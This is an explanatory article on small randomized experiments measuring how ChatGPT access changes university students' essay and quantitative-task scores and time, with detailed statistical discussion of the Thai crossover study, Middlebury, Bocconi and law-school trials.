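# How access to ChatGPT changes university students' scores and time on writing and quantitative tasks: evidence from small experiments

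## How these experiments work and what they measure

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, writes text, works through calculations and produces computer code on request. Since 2023, economists and education researchers have been testing how much it helps university students with short tasks. They set a task, let only some of the students use ChatGPT, and compare the scores and time taken. Many of these experiments are small. One, with economics students in Thailand, had 121 participants, and another, at an American liberal arts college, had 211. In experiments of this size, how researchers set up the comparison and what they count as success can matter as much as the main result.

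### A session from start to finish

Contractor and Reyes ran the American study, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), at Middlebury College in spring 2025. Students signed up for "a study on learning", with no mention of AI. Each sat at a computer behind a privacy divider and received one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. After a five-question quiz on what they already knew, they had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The software moved everyone on at 35 minutes, whether or not they had finished. Nearly every experiment of this type has a time cap like this.

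In half the computer rooms, students were allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open in a browser tab. In the other rooms, chatbots were forbidden and the open tabs were Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Both groups could use the web, so any effect is what ChatGPT adds to ordinary searching. Two proctors in each room watched for rule-breaking, and the survey software recorded how long each student took. Students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and essay points, and 30 winning tickets paid $100 each.

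Three or four people with a master's degree or doctorate then scored each essay from 0 to 10, without knowing who had written it or under which rules. Graders who knew the rules could unintentionally mark an essay down because they consider ChatGPT cheating, or up because they think it writes well. Blinding is probably never complete, since chatbot prose can be recognizable. A detection program flagged 6.6 percent of the text from rooms without AI as machine-written, and about 22 percentage points more of the text from rooms that allowed it. For their main results, Contractor and Reyes averaged the human marks with marks from a language model.

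### Comparing students with each other, or with themselves

In these experiments, researchers choose at random which students may use ChatGPT. Given enough students, the groups should then be about even in ability, motivation, typing speed and everything else that nobody measured. Students who already use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as being more confident with computers or more pressed for time. If researchers simply compared those two groups, they couldn't tell which difference produced the better essays.

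In a between-groups design, like the one at Middlebury, each student is either in the group with ChatGPT or in the group without it. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so any one assignment can leave them unequal. Among the 256 students who signed up at Middlebury, men made up about 40 percent of the group without AI and 32 percent of the group with it. About 83 percent of the group without AI had declared a major, against 73 percent of the group with it. Average grades, the more important comparison here, were nearly the same, at 3.69 and 3.67 on a four-point scale. *On variation and uncertainty* (Leppink, O’Sullivan and Winston, 2016) points out that any initial difference between randomized groups is due to chance, whatever a significance test shows. Researchers can adjust for imbalances they have measured, but they can only reduce the risk of large imbalances in other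 characteristics by recruiting more students.

In a crossover design, every student does two similar tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (Nakavachara, Potipiti and Chaiwat, 2024) used this design for its 121 students in Thailand. The score difference is a student's score with ChatGPT minus the same student's score without it. Subtracting the scores removes most of the effect of the student's own ability, since a strong writer is strong on both tasks.

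The two occasions differ in more than access to ChatGPT. Students may do better the second time because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired, and one set of tasks may be harder than the other. Experiments usually address this by having some students use ChatGPT first and others second. Suppose practice alone adds half a point to everyone's second score. Subtracting each student's score without ChatGPT from their score with it then gives a result half a point too high for those who use ChatGPT second, and half a point too low for those who use it first. With equal numbers in each order, these errors cancel in the average. If 60 students out of 100 use ChatGPT second, the average is a tenth of a point too high, which looks like an effect of ChatGPT. Differences in difficulty between the task sets can bias the result in the same way.

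Varying the order in which students work with and without ChatGPT does not remove every bias. A student who watches ChatGPT write a piece of code in the first session may be able to write something similar alone in the second. This raises unaided scores only for students who had ChatGPT first, and makes the tool look less useful than it was. Also, once every student has used ChatGPT, no unexposed group remains to compare on a later test. Researchers interested in learning therefore have a good reason to use a between-groups design, even though its groups may differ by chance.

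### Standard deviations, standard errors and intervals

Graders use different scales, so researchers often convert differences in scores into standard deviations. Suppose 50 students work with ChatGPT and 50 without, and graders mark their work out of 10. If the average is 6 with ChatGPT and 5 without, researchers divide the one-point difference by the standard deviation of the marks.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely marks spread around their average. In this example, it is 2 points in both groups. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie within two SDs of the average, so between 1 and 9 in the group without ChatGPT, where the average is 5. The two groups' averages differ by 1 point, or half an SD, so the reported effect would be 0.5 SD.

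A different 100 students would have produced a somewhat different result. The standard error estimates how much the result would typically vary from sample to sample. For a single average, it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of students (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). Here that is 2/√50, or about 0.28 points, for each group. Because both averages are uncertain, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.28² + 0.28²), or 0.4 points.

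The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.2 to 1.8 points (0.1 to 0.9 SD). It excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. But the interval is very wide, and the data are compatible with both an effect that hardly anyone would notice and one that would change a student's grade. Quadrupling the number of students would only halve the width. The standard error also determines a study's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that would have an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

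Strictly, a 95 percent confidence interval means that if the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. Leppink and his co-authors cite a more practical reading, that the average from a repeat of the study falls inside the original interval about 83 percent of the time.

The example also shows why a crossover design suits small studies. Suppose all 100 students do both tasks, and the differences between each student's two scores also have an SD of 2 points, as they would if the two scores correlated at 0.5. The standard error is then 2/√100, or 0.2 points, half the earlier figure. If students who do well on one task are no more likely to do well on the other, the differences vary more and part of this advantage is lost.

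By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. I would not rely on those labels in education, because Contractor and Reyes cite a review by Kraft of 747 randomized trials with standardized test scores, in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. The difference in raw points matters too. Leppink, O’Sullivan and Winston (2016) note in *Effect size* that averages of 50 and 51 also differ by half an SD if marks barely vary, and that one point on an 80-point exam may have no practical value.

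### Being allowed ChatGPT and using it

Students randomly given access to ChatGPT may not use it. At Middlebury, about 70 percent of the students with access did, and the rest wrote their essays without it.

The effect of access compares students who were allowed to use ChatGPT with students who were not, whether or not they used it. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on a quiz that both groups took without help straight after the essay. The standard error was 0.12 SD, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.53 SD. The effect of access is the relevant figure for a college deciding whether to permit ChatGPT, because the college can hardly force students to use it.

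The effect of use is an estimate for the students who used ChatGPT because the draw allowed them to. If access has no effect on students who don't use it, the whole 7.2 points must come from those who do, and dividing 7.2 by 0.7 gives a little over 10. Contractor and Reyes report 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD. The division also widens the interval, which runs from about 0.06 to 0.75 SD. Comparing users' scores directly with everyone else's would be easier, but it would bring back the self-selection that the draw was meant to remove.

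### Better work, faster work, more learning

Three different questions hide behind "does ChatGPT help students?"

Is the submitted work better? Graders can settle that, as long as one remembers that they are marking the student and the chatbot together.

Recorded minutes help show whether students worked faster, but only alongside their scores, because students can spend the time they save on improving the work. A tight time limit can also hide a saving. Middlebury students without AI used an average of 32.6 of their 35 minutes, and access to it changed that average by 0.2 minutes.

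To find out whether students have learned more, researchers have to test them without ChatGPT, preferably after some time has passed. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, compare the problem to cramming, where a student who studies all night may do well in the morning but remember little later. They criticize researchers for often confusing performance with learning. Their main example is a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to investigate "student learning" and reported a gain of 0.7 SD in "academic performance". They think most of this gain probably reflects success on the task at hand. Their article is a short commentary and does not re-analyze the 69 studies, but the distinction between performance and learning does not depend on a re-analysis. Better work with ChatGPT does not necessarily mean more learning,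 although the Middlebury students with access did score higher on the unaided quiz.

### Where the question came from

Much of this research follows *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), an experiment on working adults. In early 2023, when most people had never tried ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang recruited 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and half for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results blind.

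On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The group offered ChatGPT took 10 minutes less (0.8 SD), and its grades were 0.45 SD higher, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.63. These effects of access understate the effect of use, because 81 percent of those offered ChatGPT used it and 10 to 20 percent of the control group used it too.

People with weak first grades gained the most, improving their grades and working faster, while the best writers kept their grades and saved time. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because unusually low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean), but the control group shows how much. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.49 without ChatGPT and 0.25 with it.

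Noy and Zhang also had a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, which separates ChatGPT's effect on quality from its effect on speed. Grades in this group were a similar 0.39 SD higher with ChatGPT, but the group was so small that the confidence interval included zero.

There are several reasons to expect different results from students. In the version published in *Science* that July, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang say that their tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, generic writing and needed neither local knowledge nor precise facts. Coursework often needs both, and a calculation can be plainly wrong, unlike a press release. The professionals were also paid for output. Almost all who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and the editing did not raise their grades. That is enough for someone who only needs a finished press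 release, but a student who does the same with an essay may learn little.

The model was GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, and only about 30 percent of the participants had used ChatGPT before. Two years later, more than 80 percent of Middlebury students were using AI.

Later studies have often found the same narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger performers. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve by email. The better-educated group scored 0.55 SD higher without AI, but only 0.14 SD higher with GPT-4.1. They also cite studies that found the opposite. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI business advice, stronger performers did better and weaker ones did worse, and in a university debating competition, more able participants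 benefited more from AI.

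## The experiment with 121 economics students in Thailand

In the Thai experiment, economics students at two universities wrote in Thai and analyzed data in Stata, a statistics package that economists use but most programmers don't. Nakavachara and colleagues chose Thai and Stata because they expected ChatGPT to be weaker in them. Earlier studies had found that ChatGPT made people more productive in English and in popular programming languages such as Python and SQL, which had plenty of training text, but few had tested it in languages with less.

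### Why Thai and Stata were hard cases

Potipiti, one of the three authors, lists a 2023 grant for the project from the Puey Ungphakorn Institute for Economic Research, part of the Bank of Thailand. The paper first appeared in February 2024, so the students used an early version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying customers, GPT-4.

Both models did poorly in Thai. *BHASA* (2023), a collection of tests in Southeast Asian languages, includes a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In Thai, GPT-3.5 got 42 percent right and GPT-4 got 55 percent, while guessing would get about 33 percent. A smaller model that researchers had trained for this task got 77 percent. GPT-4 got 86 percent in Indonesian, but in Thai it mostly answered "neutral".

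*Thai Winograd Schemas* (2024) used sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 got 94 percent right in English and 76 percent in Thai. People also did slightly worse in Thai, but their scores fell less. GPT-4 may have done better in English partly because the English sentences were already in its training data. Neither test involves writing, and a model that misinterprets a pronoun can still produce a usable paragraph.

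The closest evidence for Stata comes from similar languages. *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (2024) compared several models in Python and in R, also a statistical language. Every model that could write working code did worse in R than in Python, though these models were much smaller than ChatGPT. *The potential of LLMs for coding with low-resource and domain-specific programming languages* (2023) describes a trial with gretl, a little-used econometrics package. A chatbot wrote short gretl programs with only minor errors and completed part of a simple coursework exercise. But the author had been giving that chatbot feedback on its gretl answers since June 2023, so it is hard to know how it would have done without this help.

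There was reason to expect ChatGPT to be less useful in Thai and Stata than in English and Python. No group worked in English or Python, so the experiment could not test this directly and could only test whether ChatGPT helped at all.

Models have improved a great deal since the experiment, and general rankings are only a rough guide to how well they handle Thai. *NitiBench+* (2026) ranked 13 models on Thai legal questions and compared the results with a general index of ability. The two rankings correlated fairly well across all 13 models (0.67) but barely among the top eight (0.19), although eight models are too few to establish a correlation.

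### Four sessions and two sets of tasks

About a third of the 121 students were men. The average GPAX (cumulative grade point average) was 3.32 out of 4, and nobody was below 2.50. All of them had a grade in econometrics, the course on statistical analysis of economic data. Eight had never used ChatGPT, 55 used it for less than half an hour a week, and 33 used it for an hour or more a week.

Each student sat four sessions of up to 20 minutes, two for writing and two for mathematics and data analysis. They had ChatGPT in one session of each kind. Nakavachara and colleagues prepared two sets of tasks, A and B, so that no student got the same questions twice. Four groups did the sets in different orders, and each group followed the same pattern for the writing sessions as for the quantitative ones.

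| Group | Students | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Set A, no ChatGPT | Set B, with ChatGPT |
| 2 | 34 | Set A, with ChatGPT | Set B, no ChatGPT |
| 3 | 44 | Set B, no ChatGPT | Set A, with ChatGPT |
| 4 | 22 | Set B, with ChatGPT | Set A, no ChatGPT |

The experiment used a crossover design and also varied which set students completed with ChatGPT. Groups 1 and 3 had ChatGPT second and groups 2 and 4 had it first, to account for practice and tiredness. Within each order, one group used ChatGPT on set A and the other on set B, in case one set was easier. With about 30 students in each group, the effects of order and set difficulty would cancel in the average.

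The four groups had 21, 34, 44 and 22 students. Sizes this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if every student had an equal chance of joining each group. Perhaps everyone in a session was put in the same group, or more people turned up on some days than on others. Uneven groups can bias the result of a crossover design if the two task sets differ in difficulty, though having unusually able students in one group does little harm.

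Three expert graders marked the work out of 10, and the students' pay depended on both their scores and their speed, whereas students at Middlebury earned nothing for speed. Paying for speed gives students a reason to hand in an answer that is just good enough, and ChatGPT makes it easier to produce one quickly. Students in Thailand finished a little sooner with ChatGPT, so some may have given up points they could have earned by working longer. Under a different pay scheme, ChatGPT might have raised scores more and saved less time.

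### Average scores and their margins of error

On average, students scored higher with ChatGPT on both kinds of task.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Average score difference | SD of score differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5.33 | 5.75 | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 3.09 | 4.74 | 1.65 | 3.67 |

(The writing averages differ by 0.42 as printed and by 0.43 before rounding.)

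These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the Puey Ungphakorn Institute reissued as a discussion paper in January 2025. The new abstract reports the same results, including the 34 percent of students who did not improve in writing and the 42 percent who did not improve in mathematics and data analysis, but its wording is different. For example, "economics students" became "participants", which makes the sample sound broader than it was.

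The last column of the table is needed to calculate a confidence interval, but many crossover studies leave it out. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 83 medical crossover trials and found that 72 percent presented their data as if two separate groups of patients had received the treatments. Only 23 percent gave a measure of precision that accounted for the pairing. Nakavachara and colleagues published the SD of the score differences, so readers can calculate the intervals from their tables.

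For writing, the standard error is 1.98/√121, or 0.18 points. With 121 students, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors, or 0.36 points, to either side of 0.43 (the multiplier matches the writing SD by coincidence). The interval therefore runs from 0.07 to 0.79 points.

For mathematics and data analysis, the standard error is 3.67/11, or 0.33 points. Multiplying it by 1.98 gives a margin of 0.66 points, so the interval runs from 0.99 to 2.31 points.

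Both intervals exclude zero, though at the lower end of the writing interval the benefit would be less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. The quantitative interval is wider, but its lower end is a whole point.

The same tables show that comparing students with themselves helped less than one might expect. The variance of a difference (its SD squared) equals the sum of the two scores' variances minus an amount that grows with their correlation. Writing scores had an SD of 1.47 both with and without ChatGPT, so their variances sum to 4.32. The variance of the differences was almost as large, at 3.92. This implies a correlation of only 0.09 between students' two writing scores, compared with 0.49 in Noy and Zhang's control group. The same calculation gives 0.22 for the quantitative tasks.

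ChatGPT may have weakened the correlation between students' two scores by helping some students more than others. Short tasks and inconsistent marking would also weaken it, as would a difference in difficulty between the task sets, because it pushes each student's two scores apart. If the correlation had been 0.5, the interval for writing would have been about 0.17 to 0.69 points.

### The effects in standard deviations

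To compare these results with other experiments, one can divide each effect by the SD of the scores without ChatGPT. For writing, 0.43/1.47 is 0.29 SD, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.54. For mathematics and data analysis, 1.65/2.91 is 0.57 SD, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.79. (These intervals treat the SDs themselves as exactly known, which makes them slightly too narrow.)

Some researchers divide by the SD of the score differences instead, which would give 0.22 for writing and 0.45 for the quantitative tasks. Both methods are legitimate, but a between-groups study has no score differences to divide by, so only the earlier pair of figures is comparable with results such as those from Middlebury.

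The Thai writing estimate is lower than the 0.45 SD that Noy and Zhang found for professionals writing in English. ChatGPT may be less useful in Thai, but the data are also compatible with it being just as helpful as in English, because the two estimates' intervals mostly overlap and the experiments differed in their participants, tasks and pay.

Measured in points, the gain from ChatGPT was almost four times as large on the quantitative tasks as on the writing tasks. In SDs it was about twice as large, because the quantitative scores were much more spread out. If a student's gain on one kind of task is unrelated to their gain on the other, the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −0.06 to 0.61 SD. ChatGPT probably helped more with the quantitative tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish this in SDs because the interval includes zero.

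The quantitative scores without ChatGPT were also very low. They averaged 3.09, with an SD of 2.91, on a scale that starts at zero, so many students must have earned almost nothing. In Stata, a command with a typing error may produce no result, so a chatbot that supplies a working command could raise a student's score from zero to several points. Even a clumsy essay, by contrast, earns some marks. This difference may partly explain the larger gain in quantitative scores, though average scores alone can't confirm it.

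### The task sets did not balance

The average score difference used in all of these calculations may be misleading because the groups were uneven in size. Groups 2 and 3, with 78 students in total, had ChatGPT for set A, while groups 1 and 4, with 43, did set A without it. The scores with ChatGPT therefore come mostly from set A, and the scores without it mostly from set B.

If set A were one point easier than set B and ChatGPT had no effect, the 78 students who had ChatGPT for set A would score a point higher with it than without it, and the other 43 would score a point lower. On average, students would score (78 − 43)/121, or 0.29 points, higher with ChatGPT, only because more of them had it for the easier set.

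More generally, each point by which A is easier than B adds 0.29 points to the raw effect, and each point by which it is harder subtracts 0.29. The order of the sessions adds a smaller error of the same kind. ChatGPT came second for 65 students and first for 56, so each point that students gain from practice adds (65 − 56)/121, or 0.07 points. Together:

raw effect = true effect + 0.29 × (how much easier A is) + 0.07 × (gain from practice)

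This assumes that set A is easier by the same amount with ChatGPT as without it, and that practice helps equally in both cases.

Nakavachara and colleagues say that the two sets of questions were equally difficult, in which case the raw effect needs no correction. But it is hard to match two sets exactly. If set A were easier by just a quarter of a point out of 10, correcting for it would lower the estimated writing gain by 0.07 and the interval would reach zero. Set A would have to be about 1.5 points easier, roughly one SD of the writing scores, to account for the whole gain of 0.43. That seems unlikely in tasks that the researchers designed to be equivalent.

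The quantitative result is much more robust to a difference in difficulty between the sets. Set A would have to be 3.4 points easier for the interval to reach zero, and 5.7 points easier to account for the whole effect.

The error could just as well go the other way. If set A was one point harder, the true writing effect is 0.72 rather than 0.43. The average scores of the four groups would show which set was easier, but the published tables don't include them, so readers can't calculate the size or direction of the bias from those tables.

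### Giving each group equal weight

Anyone with the original data could quickly correct for the unequal group sizes by calculating the average score difference within each group and then taking the plain average of the four results, instead of averaging over all 121 students. Group 1, with 21 students, would then count as much as group 3, with 44. Two of the four groups had ChatGPT for set A and two for set B, so any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel. The gain from practice would also cancel, because two groups had ChatGPT first and two had it second.

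An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the weights can matter. Ten imaginary patients receive treatments A and B, five in each order. The average difference between the treatments is 9.6 in the first order and 7.8 in the second, so the overall average is 8.7. If eight patients had followed the first order and two the second, with the same group averages, a simple average over patients would have been 9.2, while weighting the two orders equally would still have given 8.7.

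This is standard practice in medicine. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, describe the usual test for a two-group crossover trial, which averages the groups' effects without regard to their size. The price is some precision, because the smaller groups have noisier averages and now count for more. Extending their formula to four groups gives a standard error of

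(SD/4) × √(1/21 + 1/34 + 1/44 + 1/22)

With the writing SD of 1.98, this is 0.19 points instead of 0.18, though the SD within the groups may differ a little from the overall figure. The interval would be only about 5 percent wider, and the result would no longer depend on the claim that the two sets were equally hard.

Equal weights don't remove carryover, the lasting effect of having had ChatGPT in the first session. In one simulation by Sparrow and colleagues, the treatment raised scores by 2 points, and patients who received it first kept 1 point of that benefit into the second period. Their measured gain was therefore only 1 point, and the standard test averaged this with the other group's 2 points to estimate an effect of 1.5. The Thai students had different questions each time, which limits carryover, but they could have reused Stata commands from the first session, since a command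 that works on one dataset often works on another.

Sparrow and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates carryover separately, using a measurement of each patient before any treatment. The Thai experiment had no such baseline session. An alternative is to compare only the first sessions, before any student had used ChatGPT in an earlier session of the experiment. This would compare 56 students with ChatGPT to 65 without, but lose the advantage of comparing students with themselves. The margin of error for writing would grow to about ±0.53 points, more than the 0.43-point effect itself. Li and colleagues also warn against testing for carryover and then using only first-period data if the test finds some, because this biases the estimate.

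## Writing tasks: what other student experiments found

Access to ChatGPT barely changed essay scores at Middlebury. At Bocconi University in Milan, it raised the scores of first-year students' business advice by about 1 SD. That is more than three times the writing gain of 0.29 SD in Thailand. The Bocconi and Thai experiments both used GPT-4o, so something other than the model must explain the gap. A trial with American law students found clear gains on some assignments and none on others.

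### What ChatGPT changes in a written answer

Middlebury students asked ChatGPT for ideas, better sentences and complete drafts, but apparently not for outlines. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the 435 prompts in the students' ChatGPT logs. Among students with access, 57 percent asked for an explanation at least once, for example of how CRISPR might cut DNA in the wrong place. About 31 percent asked for essay text, sometimes by pasting in the whole question with its word count, and 17 percent asked for a summary of the reading. Others had ChatGPT rewrite their own paragraphs.

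Whether this help raises a score depends on the rubric. At Middlebury, graders scored accuracy, use of evidence, relevance to the question, organization, and writing style, and gave a separate mark for overall quality. Having ChatGPT polish a finished draft can raise a student's score for style and perhaps organization, and a good explanation from ChatGPT may prevent factual errors. Use of evidence is harder to improve with ChatGPT because the rubric required details from an introductory text that the researchers had written. ChatGPT had no access to that text unless the student pasted it in.

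### Middlebury: slightly better essays, no more alike

In the July 2026 version of the paper, essays by students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.25 points (0.17 SD) higher on overall quality than essays by students without it, which averaged 6.19 out of 10. If access had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.245). Other versions of the paper give somewhat different estimates.

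The 95% interval, roughly −0.12 to 0.46 SD, includes both zero and the Thai estimate, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Contractor and Reyes describe essay quality as "largely unchanged", which fairly describes the estimate, but their data are also consistent with a moderate improvement.

Scores rose slightly on all five qualities, by 0.17 SD each for organization and accuracy, 0.15 for style, 0.08 for relevance and 0.05 for evidence. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the qualities, though one would expect the smallest gain to be in evidence if ChatGPT had rarely seen the reading.

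The result also depends on who graded the essays. Contractor and Reyes recruited 311 human graders through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and also had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 grade the essays. Averaged over the five qualities, access raised the human marks by about 0.08 points and the model's marks by about 0.29. The gap was widest for accuracy, where access raised the human marks by 0.06 points and the model's by 0.41.

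One possible reason for the gap is that language models favor prose written by other language models. Another is that people without training in gene editing or blockchain miss errors that a model catches. Contractor and Reyes mention their graders' limited expertise as a reason for adding the model. The human graders also had a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders, which may have drawn their scores toward the middle and shrunk real differences. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and part of the gap may be noise, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

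Contractor and Reyes found no sign that access to ChatGPT made students' essays more alike, which is a common worry about students using the same chatbot. They used software to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. Essays on different topics averaged 0.15, essays on the same topic but different questions 0.71, and essays on the same question 0.78. Access to ChatGPT changed the similarity between essays by 0.001, with a standard error of 0.007, so even an increase of 0.02 would be hard to reconcile with these data.

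Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended questions leave room for many good answers, unlike customer support, where an earlier study found that AI made agents' writing more alike. A simpler explanation is that a third of the students with access never opened ChatGPT and many of the others only wanted something explained, so most of the essays were still largely the students' own.

### Asking for explanations or asking for text

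The average effect is small, but it differs greatly between two ways of using ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify each conversation by whether ChatGPT had done the work for the student, for instance by writing paragraphs, or had helped the student by explaining and giving feedback. About half of the users only got explanations and feedback, about a third only had work done for them, and 8 percent did both. The rest chatted about other things.

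Compared with students without AI, those who had ChatGPT do at least some of the work scored 0.54 SD higher on their essays, and those who used it for explanations or feedback scored 0.05 SD higher. (Students who did both count in both groups.) The first gain is close to what Noy and Zhang found among professionals, who mostly used ChatGPT the same way.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result because students chose how to use ChatGPT. Those who had it write for them may have been weaker writers, which would make 0.54 SD an underestimate of the tool's effect, or better at prompting, which would make it an overestimate. The group also had only 28 students, and the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.01 SD. Still, it makes sense that a finished draft would help a lot with an essay due in half an hour and explanations would help little. The advantage from the drafts was gone a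 week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

The instructions may have encouraged students to ask ChatGPT for explanations. Contractor and Reyes told them that their main task was to learn about the topic, that a test would follow, and that they should work as they normally would on a college assignment. If students are asked only to produce a good text, more of them may let ChatGPT write it.

### Bocconi: almost a point on a five-point scale

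Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) studied 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*. In November 2025, during an ordinary class, the students had to advise Bocconi on how to get its 144,000 alumni to notice and buy university merchandise. They wrote about 180 words each.

The researchers assigned 13 whole classes to four conditions. Three classes (197 students) could use ChatGPT. Three others (256 students) first played a short game that taught causal reasoning by having them explain why a plan should work and when it would fail. Four classes (351 students) had both, and three (249 students) had neither. Classes without the training played a version of the game that taught nothing.

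Twenty master's students graded the answers without knowing which condition they came from. Three graders gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, averaged over two criteria: how well the advice would make alumni aware of the merchandise, and how well it would get them to buy it.

ChatGPT raised the average score from 2.24 to 3.07. When the analysis adjusted for differences between the groups, such as admission scores, the gain was 0.86 points, or about 1 SD. Asirvatham and colleagues compare this gain to a control-group score of 2.09, which is the intercept of their adjusted regression. The group's actual average, 2.24, comes from the unadjusted regression.

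Assigning whole classes makes the result less certain. Students in a class share a teacher, a time of day and a mood, so 13 classes provide much less information than 1,053 students assigned individually. Asirvatham and colleagues calculated their standard errors from 50 smaller groups within the classes, so the standard errors are probably too small.

The effect is so large that this hardly matters. Before adjustments, ChatGPT raised scores by 0.83 points in classes without the reasoning training and by 0.91 in classes with it. Seven classes had the tool and six did not. Chance could produce a gap of almost 0.9 points only if class averages varied about as much as individual students' scores do, which is very unlikely.

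OpenAI was closely involved in the study. Two of the twelve authors list it as an affiliation, a third worked on the study while employed there, and a fourth was its paid contractor. Renda writes in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, an article on Bocconi's website, that the study grew out of a collaboration between the university and OpenAI. The researchers registered their plan in advance and kept the graders blind, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result. Neither precaution applies to the choice of task, which Renda calls "particularly well suited to an LLM" (a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT).

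### What earned marks at Bocconi

The Bocconi rubric has no criterion for style or grammar. A plan proposing email announcements and occasional social media posts scores 2 for awareness. A 5 requires many channels and concrete tactics, such as LinkedIn alumni groups, reunion events, limited-edition collections for each decade of graduates, and alumni ambassadors who earn rewards for referrals. GPT-4o readily produces such lists when asked for a marketing plan, while a first-year student who has never taken a marketing course may think of two or three items.

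Asirvatham and colleagues also found that students with ChatGPT included 2.25 more ideas in their answers than students with neither ChatGPT nor training. The sample average was 6.8 ideas. Their answers also scored 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale for coherence, meaning that causes led to effects in a clear order without contradictions. Language models counted the ideas and scored the coherence, so the concern that models favor model-written prose applies here too.

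With these measurements, one can work out roughly where the extra marks came from. In a regression that includes both features, each additional idea goes with 0.109 more points, and each point of coherence with 0.547. Multiplying these by the changes that ChatGPT produced gives

2.25 × 0.109 + 0.21 × 0.547 ≈ 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37 points

out of a total gain of 0.86. By this estimate, having more ideas was worth about twice as much as presenting them coherently. After further adjustments for the variety of ideas and for writing style, 0.36 points of the gain remain unexplained.

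Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT improved the substance of the advice as well as the presentation. Their evidence is suggestive, but the unexplained part could include features of presentation that they didn't measure. They also didn't randomly assign students to write more ideas or clearer ones, so graders may have given some of the marks that the regression attributes to ideas for something else.

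A comparison with expert answers supports this conclusion. A marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and an alumnus each wrote advice without AI. Students' answers were 0.6 to 0.9 SD closer to all three experts' answers when the students had ChatGPT. This measure doesn't rely on the graders, although it may pick up similar wording as well as similar ideas.

More original answers scored lower in the same kind of regression, by about 0.3 points for each SD of distance between their ideas and everyone else's. The reasoning training made answers more distinctive and more explicit about why a plan would work, changes that many teachers would welcome, but students who received only the training scored slightly lower than those who received nothing. The training results come from random assignment, unlike the regressions on individual features.

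ChatGPT itself made the answers neither more nor less distinctive, which agrees with the Middlebury result. The Bocconi measure is less suited to the question, though, because it compares each student with all 1,052 others, including those without ChatGPT. It would therefore only partly reflect any increase in similarity among ChatGPT users' answers.

### Law students: gains on four assignments out of six

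Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools with upper-level law students. OpenAI's o1-preview spends extra computing time planning its response before it writes. Vincent AI, a commercial product owned by vLex, looks up legal sources, bases its answers on them and supplies ready-made prompts. OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money.

The 127 students came from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. Each completed two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, they received training on the tools beforehand, and the assignments resembled the work of a first- or second-year lawyer. The students drafted an email to a client, a memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a request to a court to combine cases, and a letter about whether an employee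 could join a competitor, and they analyzed a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the work on four of the six assignments. The gains were roughly 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Across twelve comparisons between a tool and no AI, chance alone would produce less than one significant result on average, so the eight significant results are convincing as a group.

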